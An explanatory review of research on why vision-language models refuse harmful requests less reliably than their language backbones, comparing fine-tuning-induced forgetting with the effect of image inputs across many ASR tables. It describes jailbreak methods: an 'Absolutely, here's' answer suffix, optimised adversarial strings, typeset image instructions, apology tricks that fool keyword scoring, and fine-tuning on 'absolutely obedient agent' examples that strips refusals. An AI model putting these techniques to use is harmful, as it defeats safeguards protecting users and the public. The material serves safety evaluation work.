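# Why vision-language models are easier to jailbreak than text-only models: fine-tuning and forgetting versus image inputs

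## What are the two explanations, and how could they be told apart?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually make one by adding vision to a finished language model, called the backbone, which in most cases has already been trained to refuse harmful requests. The resulting VLM often refuses them less reliably than its backbone does. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) asked two models for effective ways to spread fake news that incites violence. Vicuna 13B, a language model, declined and explained why. LLaVA 13B, a VLM with Vicuna as its backbone, replied with a list of techniques.

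Researchers have offered two explanations. The first is that the training that adds vision weakens the backbone's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because a network can lose an old behaviour while it learns a new one. The second is that this tendency largely survives in the weights, but an image in the input keeps it from working. If training is the cause, the VLM is also less safe on text-only requests, and better training data might prevent the loss. If the image is the cause, text-only requests stay about as safe as before, and a fix has to deal with images.

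### How a vision-language model is built

The usual VLM has three parts. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns an image into a series of vectors, roughly one for each patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the format of the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside a language model. The backbone then processes the converted image vectors and the text as one sequence and generates the answer. *V-GIFT* (2026) still describes this as the standard architecture.

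*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, and most of the early safety studies examined some version of it. In the first version, the projector was a single matrix W. For an image X, the encoder g produces features Z = g(X), and the projector produces H = W · Z, which goes into the backbone alongside the words of the request. Training has two stages. Both aim to raise the probability of a reference answer, token by token, given the image and the instruction, but they update different sets of weights.

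- In the first stage, the model learns from 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The encoder and the backbone stay frozen, and only W changes.
- In the second stage, it learns from 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images. W and the backbone's own weights change, while the encoder stays frozen.

A backbone could lose its refusals in the second stage. The objective rewards only the reference answer, so it preserves refusals only if some of the training examples contain them. "Vision-language fine-tuning" means the whole process of turning a backbone into a VLM, and many papers call this process visual instruction tuning.

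Developers of newer models keep the same order of stages but train more of the weights. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the projector first, then the encoder, projector and backbone together on about a trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL's developers mixed text-only data into the second stage to preserve the backbone's language abilities, a precaution against forgetting in general. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar progression from training the newly added parts to training the full model.

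Developers could avoid the risk by freezing the backbone and training only the projector. But *VILA* (2023) found that this gave a shallow connection between images and text, while fine-tuning the backbone also connected them in the deeper layers. Fine-tuning the backbone became the norm. Developers either update all of its weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

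Some designs do preserve the original weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model, so that text positions can read from the image. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-Multimodal, which keeps the language model frozen and adds a LoRA module for images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters, which they attached to frozen language models as large as GLM-5.2, with 743 billion parameters.

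| Model | What the first stage trains | What later stages train | Backbone's own weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | Projector | Projector and backbone | Changed |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Projector | All parts | Changed |
| MOSS-VL (2026) | Projector and cross-attention layers | All parts | Changed |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (2025) | Projector | Projector, encoder and an added LoRA module | Unchanged, with LoRA on top |
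| GLM-5.2 with adapter (2026) | Projector | Projector | Unchanged |

All five are adapted models, built by adding vision to an existing language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that many multimodal models are still built this way. The alternative is a natively multimodal model, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines as a single model trained from scratch on interleaved images and text, so that the two share the network's capacity throughout.

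### Safety alignment and the counting of refusals

Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The usual methods include fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards answers people prefer (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It can be elaborate, such as a role-play script or a picture with computed, nearly invisible changes. With VLMs, it can also be as simple as a harmful question next to an ordinary photograph.

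The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. There are two common ways to decide what counts as an answer.

Keyword matching searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if none appears. The method is easy to run and repeatable, but it both overcounts and undercounts successful attacks. It counts a model as jailbroken when the model refuses in unusual words, or ignores the request and describes the picture. It also misses harmful answers that contain an apology. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) told three VLMs to answer each question and then add an apology. The measured ASR on FigStep, a set of harmful instructions typeset as images, fell to nearly zero, although the instruction did nothing to stop the models from answering.

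A judge model classifies a response as harmful or safe, given the request. Llama-Guard, a language model trained for this purpose, is a common choice. Judge models make mistakes too. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that Llama-Guard classified as safe a fake product review that a VLM had written on request to manipulate sales. They therefore kept keyword matching as their main method and used the judge as a check.

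The effect of the scoring method on ASR depends on the test. For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, Zong and colleagues' two methods gave almost the same ASR on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions: 6.5 per cent by keywords and 6.9 per cent by the judge. On the unsafe questions of XSTest, which tests the border between harmful and harmless wording, ASR was 26.5 per cent by keywords and 11 per cent by the judge. Guo and colleagues compared the methods response by response, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Most of their values were near or below zero. Two methods can therefore give similar rates but classify different responses as harmful, so a small difference in ASR between two models deserves little trust unless it appears under both kinds of scoring.

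Pantazopoulos and colleagues avoided the problem by reading all 1,800 responses themselves and sorting them into refusals, harmful answers, neutral answers and unusable text. The neutral category catches responses that keywords would misread, such as advice against discrimination in reply to a question about screening job candidates by race. Even human readers agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674 on a sample of 100 responses, where 1 means perfect agreement.

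### The two claims

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier learned behaviour when a network is trained on something else. It happens because the same weights serve many behaviours, and each training step adjusts them to fit the new examples regardless of the effect on the old behaviours.

Zong and colleagues apply this idea to refusals. They write that fine-tuning can cause "forgetting of safety alignment previously learned by the underpinning LLM", and they also blame harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. Pantazopoulos and colleagues similarly write that visual instruction tuning "imposes a forgetting effect on an LLM's safety guardrails". They suggest treating refusal as a separate task, which a model can forget if later training doesn't include it. Both groups base the claim on finding that VLMs gave harmful answers more often than the LLMs they were built on.

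Guo and colleagues instead attribute VLMs' vulnerability to "the inclusion of visual inputs" and explicitly rule out forgetting and fine-tuning as the cause. In their view, safety alignment remains "largely intact" after fine-tuning, but adding an image compromises it. As evidence, they report that harmful and harmless requests are separate in the model's internal features when the input is text, but become less distinct when an image is included. They are more cautious in the abstract, where they call the explanation "tentative".

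The two positions partly overlap. Zong and colleagues attribute damage to fine-tuning but grant that images add new risks. Guo and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may erase some useful knowledge, though they do not count refusals among the losses. The main disagreement is over how much of the rise in harmful answers is already there before any image enters the input.

### A comparison with four cells

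When a language model refuses a harmful request but a VLM answers it, the cause could be the VLM's changed weights or the image in its input. A fair test changes only one of these at a time.

Write R(weights, input) for the rate of harmful answers to a fixed set of requests. The weights are either original or fine-tuned, and the input is either text alone or the same text with an image. Two differences then correspond to the two claims:

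- fine-tuning effect = R(fine-tuned, text) − R(original, text)
- image effect = R(fine-tuned, image) − R(fine-tuned, text)

The fine-tuning effect and the image effect always add up to the gap between the original language model on text and the VLM with an image. If forgetting explains the problem, the fine-tuning effect should make up most of that gap. If Guo and colleagues are right, the fine-tuning effect should be close to zero and the image effect should be large.

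That leaves a fourth combination, the original weights with an image. The following rates are invented for illustration.

| Rate of harmful answers (invented) | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 5% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 20% | 60% |

The fine-tuning effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points, and the image effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The image effect is larger, but part of it depends on fine-tuning, because with the original weights the same image raises the rate by only 30 − 5 = 25 points. The difference, 40 − 25 = 15 points, is the interaction, the part of the rise that appears only when fine-tuned weights and an image are combined. The full rise of 55 points therefore consists of 15 from fine-tuning alone, 25 from the image alone and 15 from the combination.

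Those last 15 points belong to neither factor alone, so how they are counted depends on which change an analyst makes first. If the weights change first and the image is added second, fine-tuning accounts for 15 points and the image for 40. In the reverse order, the image accounts for 25 and fine-tuning for 30, so fine-tuning looks like the larger cause. Both calculations are correct. When the interaction is large, there is no single answer to which factor is the cause, because removing either one would also remove the shared part.

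The size of the interaction depends on the fourth cell as well as the first three. If the first three stayed at 5, 20 and 60 per cent and the fourth were 45 per cent, the interaction would be zero and the two effects would add up. If the fourth were 5 per cent, an image would have no effect on the original weights, and the whole 40-point image effect would depend on fine-tuning. This could plausibly happen because LLaVA's second stage consists of images with helpful answers, so a model might learn to answer whenever an image is present and still refuse the same request in plain text. Without the fourth cell, researchers would attribute this behaviour to the image rather than to training.

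The size of an interaction also depends on the unit. In the invented example, the image adds more percentage points to the fine-tuned model's rate than to the original's, but it multiplies the original's rate by six and the fine-tuned model's by only three. Percentage points are the natural unit for measuring how many more harmful answers people would receive, but an interaction of a few points is weak evidence of any particular mechanism.

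### Where the fourth cell exists

A language model without a projector cannot take an image, so the fourth cell requires a VLM with a frozen backbone. LLaVA is in this state at the end of its first training stage, when the projector works and Vicuna's weights are still unchanged. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) keeps both the encoder and the language model frozen through all stages to study how image features enter the language model. Lee and colleagues' adapters show that using a frozen language model also works at very large sizes. In their test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about pictures, with the images and 42.3 per cent without them. That comparison covers both cells of the top row, but the study did not test refusals.

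Freezing the backbone does not fully separate the two explanations, because a trained projector can change behaviour by itself. Lee and colleagues first trained their projectors on answers with an empty reasoning section. With the smallest language model they tested, only 19 per cent of responses on MMMU-Pro then contained any reasoning, even with the reasoning mode switched on. The language model's weights had not changed, but the image vectors had come to work like an instruction in the prompt. A projector trained on compliant answers could in principle suppress refusals in the same way, and this would appear in the fourth cell as an effect of the image.

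Phi-4-Multimodal is a borderline case. Its language model is frozen, but a LoRA module changes the network's computation for images, so they are in effect processed by fine-tuned weights. On text, its safety is close to that of the language model alone. In Microsoft's judge-based tests, 4 per cent of its responses contained harmful content, compared with 3.75 per cent for Phi-4-Mini. When known jailbreak texts preceded the request, the figures were 2.25 and 1.25 per cent. These results are what one would expect if text requests run mostly on the frozen weights, but they don't show how safe the model is when given an image.

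Natively multimodal models have no original weights to compare with. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) presents such training as a way to avoid the weaknesses of adding vision late, but it also removes the top row of the table, so researchers can measure only the image effect in these models. Similarly, an adapted model had no refusals to forget if its developers added vision before any safety training.

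### What a fair comparison requires

The requests must stay the same in every cell. This is possible with explicit harm, where the text states the harmful aim and the picture is incidental. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a suitable collection, VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 malicious questions with harmless images. A model can answer each question without the image. With image-borne harm, which only the picture conveys, removing the image also removes the harmful request. The remaining text may be innocent, so a low rate in the text column would not be evidence that the model refuses harmful requests.

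"With an image" also needs a definition, because a blank square, a random photograph, a relevant photograph and a typeset instruction may have quite different effects. The scoring method has to be the same across the cells. Otherwise, a VLM that talks about the picture would look more dangerous than a language model that has no picture.

Few of the early studies meet all these conditions, and they cover different cells. Zong and colleagues gave identical texts to each backbone and to its VLM without an image, which isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Pantazopoulos and colleagues always gave the VLM an image, even if only a white one, and compared it with the language model on text. The difference they measured combines both effects, so it cannot show by itself that fine-tuning is responsible. Guo and colleagues covered every cell except the original weights with an image, but they compared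 internal features, not rates of harmful answers. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation* tests the VLM with five kinds of input, two of them without an image, and describes those two as tests of the backbone. However, both use the fine-tuned weights, so any forgetting happened before the comparison starts.

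## Do VLMs answer more harmful text requests than the language models they were built from?

The open VLMs of 2023 and 2024 mostly do answer more harmful text requests than the language models they were built from, even without an image. The difference ranges from almost nothing to more than twenty percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Of the two 2024 studies that support the forgetting explanation, Zong and colleagues' study gives the clearer evidence, because Pantazopoulos and colleagues always gave the VLMs an image.

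### The same text for both models

Zong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose backbones are the two sizes of Vicuna-1.5. They also tested MiniGPT-v2, whose backbone is Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each backbone and its VLM received the same requests in three forms:

- **AdvBench, plain:** about 500 openly harmful instructions.
- **AdvBench with a suffix:** the same instructions, followed by an order to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". A model that starts this way has already agreed to help.
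- **XSTest:** 200 unsafe questions, such as how to shoot a person, and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as how to shoot a photo.

They scored the responses by keyword matching. The table gives the percentage of requests that each backbone answered, then the percentage that its VLM answered.

| Backbone → VLM | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
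| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 69.42 → 78.27 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0 → 19.04 | 7.5 → 22.5 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

Every figure rose even though the requests contained no images. The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, may also differ within the pairs, because Zong and colleagues used a model's default system prompt whenever it had one. In Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 1.8 per cent of the time with one system prompt and 5.5 per cent with another, before any fine-tuning. A difference of that kind could account for the smallest gaps in the table, but probably not the largest.

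The VLMs also answered more of the safe questions, so fine-tuning reduced over-refusal too. Were they worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just readier to answer both? Signal detection theory offers a rough check. It treats a refusal as the result of a harm score that exceeds a threshold, and it measures the distance between the average scores of unsafe and safe requests:

d′ = z(share of safe requests answered) − z(share of unsafe requests answered)

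Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For Vicuna-7B, d′ = 0.64 + 1.31 = 1.95, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B it is 1.35 + 0.63 = 1.98. The same calculation gives 2.28 and 2.33 for the 13-billion-parameter pair, and 2.36 and 2.19 for Llama-2 and MiniGPT-v2. If the scores are roughly normal and the keywords are reliable, the VLMs distinguished the two kinds of text about as well as their backbones did, and fine-tuning had mainly raised the threshold for refusing.

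### Why the size of the gap depends on the test

A higher refusal threshold changes a model's response only to requests whose harmfulness scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. Most AdvBench instructions are so openly harmful that LLaVA still refused them. Its 7-billion-parameter version answered about 16 more instructions than Vicuna, which doubled the share answered but added only 3 percentage points. On XSTest, which contains more borderline wording, the same model's rate rose by 17 points.

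However, the most sensitive test varies by model. LLaVA-13B's rate rose by 4.5 points on XSTest and by 24 points with the suffix. Vicuna-13B already answered half of the requests with the suffix, so many of them were probably close to its threshold for refusal. MiniGPT-v2's rate rose most on plain AdvBench, where it answered nearly 100 requests, all of which Llama-2 had refused.

Testing with harmful requests alone can also miss damage from vision-language fine-tuning altogether. In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared four LLaVA models with the language models they were built from, sending 100 harmful instructions straight to the language model and using GPT-3.5 as the judge. After fine-tuning, ASR rose from 2 to 20 per cent for an early Vicuna-7B and from 2 to 6 per cent for Vicuna-1.5-7B, close to Zong and colleagues' result for that model. It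 stayed at 1 per cent for Vicuna-1.5-13B and at zero for a 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model. But when Tu and colleagues added strings of characters optimised to break each model, ASR for the Llama pair was 23 per cent before fine-tuning and 86 per cent after it.

The gaps also depend on how responses are scored. When Zong and colleagues rescored their responses with Llama-Guard, the gaps for MiniGPT-v2 remained on all three harmful sets. LLaVA-1.5-7B still showed a gap on plain AdvBench (2.5 against 6.92 per cent) and on unsafe XSTest (1.5 against 11), but not with the suffix. The 13-billion pair showed almost no gap on plain AdvBench (0.19 against 0.38 per cent) and none on XSTest (1 per cent for both models), but still had a gap of 17 points with the suffix.

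The same model can score very differently depending on the test and judge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a collection of general text instructions. On their own set of 330 requests, GPT-4 rated 16.1 per cent of the resulting model's answers fully harmful. On AdvBench with keyword scoring, the model's ASR was 5.2 per cent. A reported rise in ASR from fine-tuning therefore means little unless the test is named.

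### Harmful examples in the training data

Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training data, and it classified 247 examples as unsafe, well under one in a thousand. These included explicit sexual material, insults to religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. Part of the data comes from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and language models generated much of the rest.

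Zong and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained both sizes of LLaVA, once with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the backbone's weights, and once with LoRA. The table gives the keyword-based ASR in per cent.

| Version | 7B: plain | 7B: suffix | 7B: XSTest, unsafe | 13B: plain | 13B: suffix | 13B: XSTest, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (backbone) | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 |
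| LLaVA, full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA, full, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.5 |

Cleaning the data lowered every figure, but none fell to the backbone's level. With full fine-tuning, cleaning closed about a fifth of the gap on plain AdvBench for both model sizes. On XSTest, it closed a quarter of the gap for the smaller model and more than three quarters for the larger one. Zong and colleagues conclude that harmful examples explain only part of the problem.

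Llama-Guard misses some harmful text, so the cleaned data probably still contained some, which weakens the remaining gap as evidence for forgetting. It is also less clear that cleaning improved safety, because by Llama-Guard's scores the cleaned 7-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning was less safe on plain AdvBench than the uncleaned one, at 9.42 against 6.92 per cent. Zong and colleagues give one figure per version and no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell whether such small differences would recur. Later studies examine the same question with other filtered data.

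Their ability tests provide separate evidence that fine-tuning erased some of what the language model knew. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Vicuna-7B scored 48.6 per cent and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.5. The cleaned version scored 37.7, so the flagged examples caused little of that loss. But models that lost more knowledge did not consistently lose more refusals. MiniGPT-v2 had the smallest MMLU drop of the three, about 4 points, and by far the largest rise on plain AdvBench.

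Because cleaning was not enough, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset that teaches VLMs to refuse harmful requests. It covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Its training part has 2,000 images, taken from collections of private photographs, hateful and political memes, harmful objects and deceptive advertisements. Roughly half are harmful. The paper's main text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images, but its appendix reverses the two numbers. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a refusal that explains the harm. Each safe image comes with two instructions, a harmless one with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. A version of GPT-4 with vision wrote these instructions and responses, about 3,000 pairs in total.

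VLGuard's test set has another 1,000 images, 558 safe and 442 harmful. An author checked 100 of GPT-4's harm judgements and agreed with 81. Fine-tuning on VLGuard brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero on many tests.

### Why LoRA looked less safe

With W as a layer's original weights and A and B as LoRA's small added matrices, the layer computes this output for an input x:

y = W · x + B · A · x

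If W has k rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. r, called the rank, is much smaller than k or d. As *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, developers can add B · A to W, so the model runs as fast as it did without LoRA. *OnceSelect* (2026) uses a rank of 128 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that rank, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.

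When trained on the original data, the LoRA versions had a higher ASR than the fully fine-tuned ones in every column of the table, even though LoRA changes less of the model and might be expected to cause less forgetting. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data, and so picks up more from the few harmful examples. Consistent with this, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results when the models were retrained without those examples.

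The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is another possible cause. *OnceSelect* trains LLaVA's LoRA matrices at 0.0002, ten times the 0.00002 that *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives for full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also found LoRA less safe on Alpaca, with 25.2 per cent harmful answers against 16.1 per cent for full fine-tuning. But their LoRA run had a higher learning rate and updated the weights after every 16 examples instead of every 128. Full fine-tuning with 16 examples per update produced 23.6 per cent, which removes most of the difference. When its learning rate was also raised from 0.00002 to 0.00005, it produced 46.4 per cent.

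*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning more carefully, but on a different task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. It describes choosing a suitable learning rate for each method on separate data and then training 15 models with each. LoRA classified 84.5 per cent of prompts correctly and full fine-tuning 84.1 per cent. An earlier comparison with other learning rates had been inconclusive. This shows how easily the effects of training settings can be mistaken for effects of the method, though it does not show that the two methods are equally safe for VLMs. A high learning rate could also have increased the influence of the 247 harmful examples on Zong and colleagues' LoRA models, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

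### The study that always used an image

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three VLMs with the language models they were built from: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They took 40 questions from an existing jailbreak collection, five for each of eight forbidden uses. The uses range from malware and fraud to political campaigning and unqualified legal advice. They asked each question on its own and after each of four jailbreak prompts, which had previously got ChatGPT to answer such requests.

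The 200 queries include 40 plain ones and 160 with a jailbreak prompt. Each language model answered all 200 once. Each VLM answered them twice, once with a relevant picture from LLaVA's training data and once with a plain white image. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,800 responses by hand and discarded 38 as unusable.

All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built from. LLaVA's rate was 27.5 percentage points above Vicuna's with jailbreak prompts and 6 points above it without them, a difference of only two or three of the 40 plain questions. The Qwen and InternLM pairs showed the same pattern, with fewer harmful answers overall.

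Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the white image to simulate text-only use, but the VLMs still convert it into image vectors, which the language models never received. On plain questions, the VLMs gave harmful answers more often with the relevant picture than with the white image, but with jailbreak prompts they did so more often with the white image. The weights were the same in both cases, so the images must have caused the difference.

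Pantazopoulos and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap between VLMs and their backbones. One is that a model has competing objectives, because it has to follow the instruction and also keep to its safety training. They saw no reason to think this conflict is worse in VLMs. The other is forgetting, which they considered "more plausible" because the model has to learn a whole new kind of input during fine-tuning. They tested neither explanation, and they acknowledge that they did not explore removing the image.

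Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 80,000 of LLaVA's image-text examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 18.8 per cent. Their test has the same weakness, however, because the fine-tuned model received an image of random noise with every request.

Zong and colleagues' text-only results make it more likely that fine-tuning contributed to LLaVA's gap. For the same pair of models, they found a gap of 1.7 points on plain requests and 24.4 points with the suffix, so a large gap under attack can arise in this pair without any image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues' gaps of 6 and 27.5 points follow a similar pattern. Subtracting one study's figures from the other's would not isolate the effect of the image, because the requests, attacks and scoring all differ.

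### What the text-only comparison establishes

Zong and colleagues' results are strong evidence that images don't account for the entire problem. In their three pairs, the fine-tuning effect was positive on every harmful set under keyword scoring. At least one of these effects in each pair remained large under Llama-Guard scoring.

The same results are also consistent with the claim that safety alignment stays largely intact. LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused about 93 per cent of plain AdvBench instructions, and the 13-billion version refused about 98 per cent. MiniGPT-v2 refused 81 per cent. Its backbone, Llama-2, had undergone extensive safety training with human feedback, whereas LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, had learned from ShareGPT conversations after its developers filtered out inappropriate content. More thorough safety training evidently did not prevent Llama-2 from losing refusals here. But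 MiniGPT-v2 also differs from LLaVA in its training data, its projector and its use of LoRA, so it is unclear which of these differences caused its larger drop in refusals.

The evidence also covers only a few backbones, all now old. Text-only results exist for other VLMs, but without the backbones' refusal rates on the same requests, they don't show whether fine-tuning weakened the models' refusals, left them unchanged or strengthened them. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that LLaVA and VILA models are poor at refusing harmful text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 per cent of harmful text requests and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6 per cent.

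The text-only comparison also can't show how much adding an image increases harmful answers. Comparing LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on AdvBench and VLGuard doesn't measure this either. The model answered 6 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, without images, and 87 per cent of the harmful instructions paired with a safe image in VLGuard's test set, but many of the VLGuard instructions refer to the picture, for example by asking for personal details about the people in it.

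## Is harmful training data to blame, or the fine-tuning itself?

Harmful training data is probably not the whole cause. Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA without the harmful examples they had found, and it still answered more harmful requests than Vicuna, as measured by keyword scoring. Later experiments with stricter filtering also suggest that harmful data is not the only cause. It is less clear whether harmless training erases the model's refusal behavior or leaves it in the weights but makes requests less likely to trigger it.

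### Three processes called forgetting

Papers use the word "forgetting" for at least three processes. A model may learn to give harmful answers from examples in its fine-tuning data, though this is strictly learning rather than forgetting. A model may also stop refusing after training on harmless data, because the weight updates overwrite the mechanism that produced its refusals. Or the updates may leave that mechanism intact but change what triggers it, so the model could still refuse but usually doesn't.

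These processes lead to different predictions. If harmful examples are the cause, removing them should preserve the refusals. If harmless training erases refusals, filtering the data won't help, and restoring them would require something like the original safety training. If the refusals remain but nothing triggers them, a few reminders should bring them back, even for kinds of harm that the reminders don't mention. All three processes could occur in the same model.

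### What text-only fine-tuning does

Harmful examples remove refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and after only five weight updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 0.3 to 50 per cent. The 247 examples that Llama-Guard flagged in LLaVA's data would therefore be more than enough to have this effect if used alone, but they made up less than a thousandth of that data.

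However, fine-tuning examples don't have to be harmful to remove refusals. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten conversations in which the model introduces itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, but fine-tuning on them also removed most refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on different data.

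| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3 → 80.0 | 1.8 → 91.8 |
| 10 obedience examples | 0 → 68.2 | 0 → 87.3 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| LLaVA's image instructions | 0 → 18.8 | not tested |

The system prompt stayed the same within each before-and-after pair, so it can't explain the rise. Ordinary instruction data weakened refusals in every case, though much less than the attacks did. LLaVA's data weakened them about as much as Alpaca's. Adding vision may therefore be no worse for refusals than other instruction tuning, although the LLaVA version also received a noise image with each request. Qi and colleagues, like Pantazopoulos and colleagues, name forgetting and competing objectives as possible reasons.

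Some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts that He and colleagues (2024) selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in a model's internal representations or in the weight updates they cause, and found that fine-tuning on them weakened safety. Examples formatted as lists, bullet points or math were among the most damaging. A filter that screens for harmful content would not remove these examples, because their content is harmless.

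In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the training data's content from the effect of the fine-tuning process. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had generated itself. With the self-generated answers, harmful responses increased much less, and after one pass through Dolly they decreased. They conclude that new content causes most of the damage, rather than the fine-tuning process.

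A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes the weights relatively little. The result could therefore reflect smaller updates rather than new knowledge pushing out old knowledge. It is also unclear how much safety training the model had before fine-tuning, because the paper calls it instruction-tuned but links to the version without instruction tuning.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that training on harmless audio data also weakens refusals in models that process sound, and that the vulnerability depends on the design of the audio encoder.

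### A VLM trained on filtered data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a VLM directly in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They first filtered LLaVA's captions and instructions, dropping any example if Llama-Guard 3 flagged its text as unsafe or a classifier flagged its image as explicit. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the remaining data with LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe and measured safety every 400 steps.

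The text-only requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe instructions in 44 categories, and WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests using jailbreak tactics. Llama-Guard 3 classified the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) on these requests rose as training progressed.

| Measure, in per cent | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After vision-language fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on SORRY-Bench | 6.5 | 26.2 |
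| ASR on WildJailbreak | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Average text ASR | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| Refusals of safe questions (XSTest) | 68.0 | 19.6 |
| Average accuracy on seven ability tests | 51.4 | 51.4 |

WildJailbreak must account for nearly nine tenths of the weight in the average ASR to produce these figures, so the 44-point rise mostly reflects requests that use jailbreak tactics. On SORRY-Bench, the rise was about 20 points, close to the 19 points that Zong and colleagues found for MiniGPT-v2 on plain AdvBench and that Qi and colleagues found with LLaVA's data. All three models started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, though the tests differ.

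Llama-Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the answers. If it misses some kind of harm, examples of that kind stay in the training data, but it probably won't count similar answers as harmful either. Most of the measured rise in harmful answers should therefore involve kinds of harm that the filter could detect and remove, so leftover harmful examples are a less likely explanation here than in Zong and colleagues' retraining. However, the main results include no version trained on the unfiltered data, so they don't show how much the filtering helped.

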